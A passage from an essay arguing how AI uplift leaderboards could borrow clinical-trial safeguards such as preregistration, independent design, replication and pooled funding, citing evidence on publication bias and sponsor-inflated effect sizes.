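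*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (Zou, Becker and colleagues, 2018) compared 142 trials of 37 neurological and psychiatric drugs from before and after the law. The share of registered trials rose from 64% to 100%, and the share with results in the public registry rose from 10% to 100%. Before the law, companies and researchers were about 1.5 times as likely to publish a positive trial as one with a negative or unclear result, but afterwards they published all of them. Only 41 of the trials came after the law, and every drug in the study won approval, so the study has no data on drugs that failed to win it.

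Trial registration has a patchier record elsewhere. Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, found that researchers had registered 70% of 322 trials, but only a third of those in advance. Trials with late or missing registration tended to report larger effects, although the difference could be due to chance. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites evidence that some researchers left finished trials marked "ongoing" to avoid disclosing the results. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, found that 74% of late-stage trials in leading journals had at least one discrepancy between the registry and the published paper.

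A registry therefore needs someone to check it. A leaderboard operator can penalize a developer by refusing to list its product. Arena already prevents developers from stopping the test of a public model, and an uplift leaderboard could apply the same rule to every trial from the day it is registered.

A registry can't cover trials that a developer runs privately on its own staff. But testing the winner again removes the advantage it got from luck, as new votes do on Arena. In the example of ten useless variants, the best one's expected result in a new trial is zero. That trial would need 200 people, a tenth of the 2,000 in the first ten trials.

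Repeating trials would probably shrink many honest results too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that in the social and behavioural sciences, effects in repeated studies are typically less than half as large as in the originals. Requiring a second trial is probably the most efficient of the six rules for guarding against luck, but it doesn't fix a weak comparison group or convenient tasks if it keeps the same design.

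That is the main reason to have an independent body design the trials. *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) found that the same educational programme had effects 1.7 times as large when its developer ran or paid for the study. It also found some evidence that developers suppress disappointing results.

Evidence from psychiatry is mixed. In *Effectiveness of second generation antipsychotics*, five of six company-sponsored trials favoured the sponsor's drug and the sixth found no difference. But *Are the results of open randomised controlled trials comparing antipsychotic drugs* found that, on average, trials did not favour the sponsor's drug when the outcome was how many patients stopped treatment. This outcome is fairly objective, so sponsors may have less room to influence it.

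Independence is also expensive. A precise comparison of two systems could cost about $1 million in wages. An operator that charged developers for the comparison would have the same conflict of interest as Arena. Developers could instead pay equal fees into a common fund and have no say over tasks or participants. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests that developers work with government AI safety institutes on studies of harmful uses, and those institutes could also oversee trials of ordinary work if governments were willing to pay.

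Delay is the hardest problem to avoid. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to use the same version of the model throughout a study, but admits that AI changes too fast for traditional experiments to keep up. It also says that nobody has yet tested whether its 33 guidelines improve research. An operator that followed all six rules would often publish scores for models that developers had already replaced. Smaller trials would be quicker, but chance would affect the ranking more.
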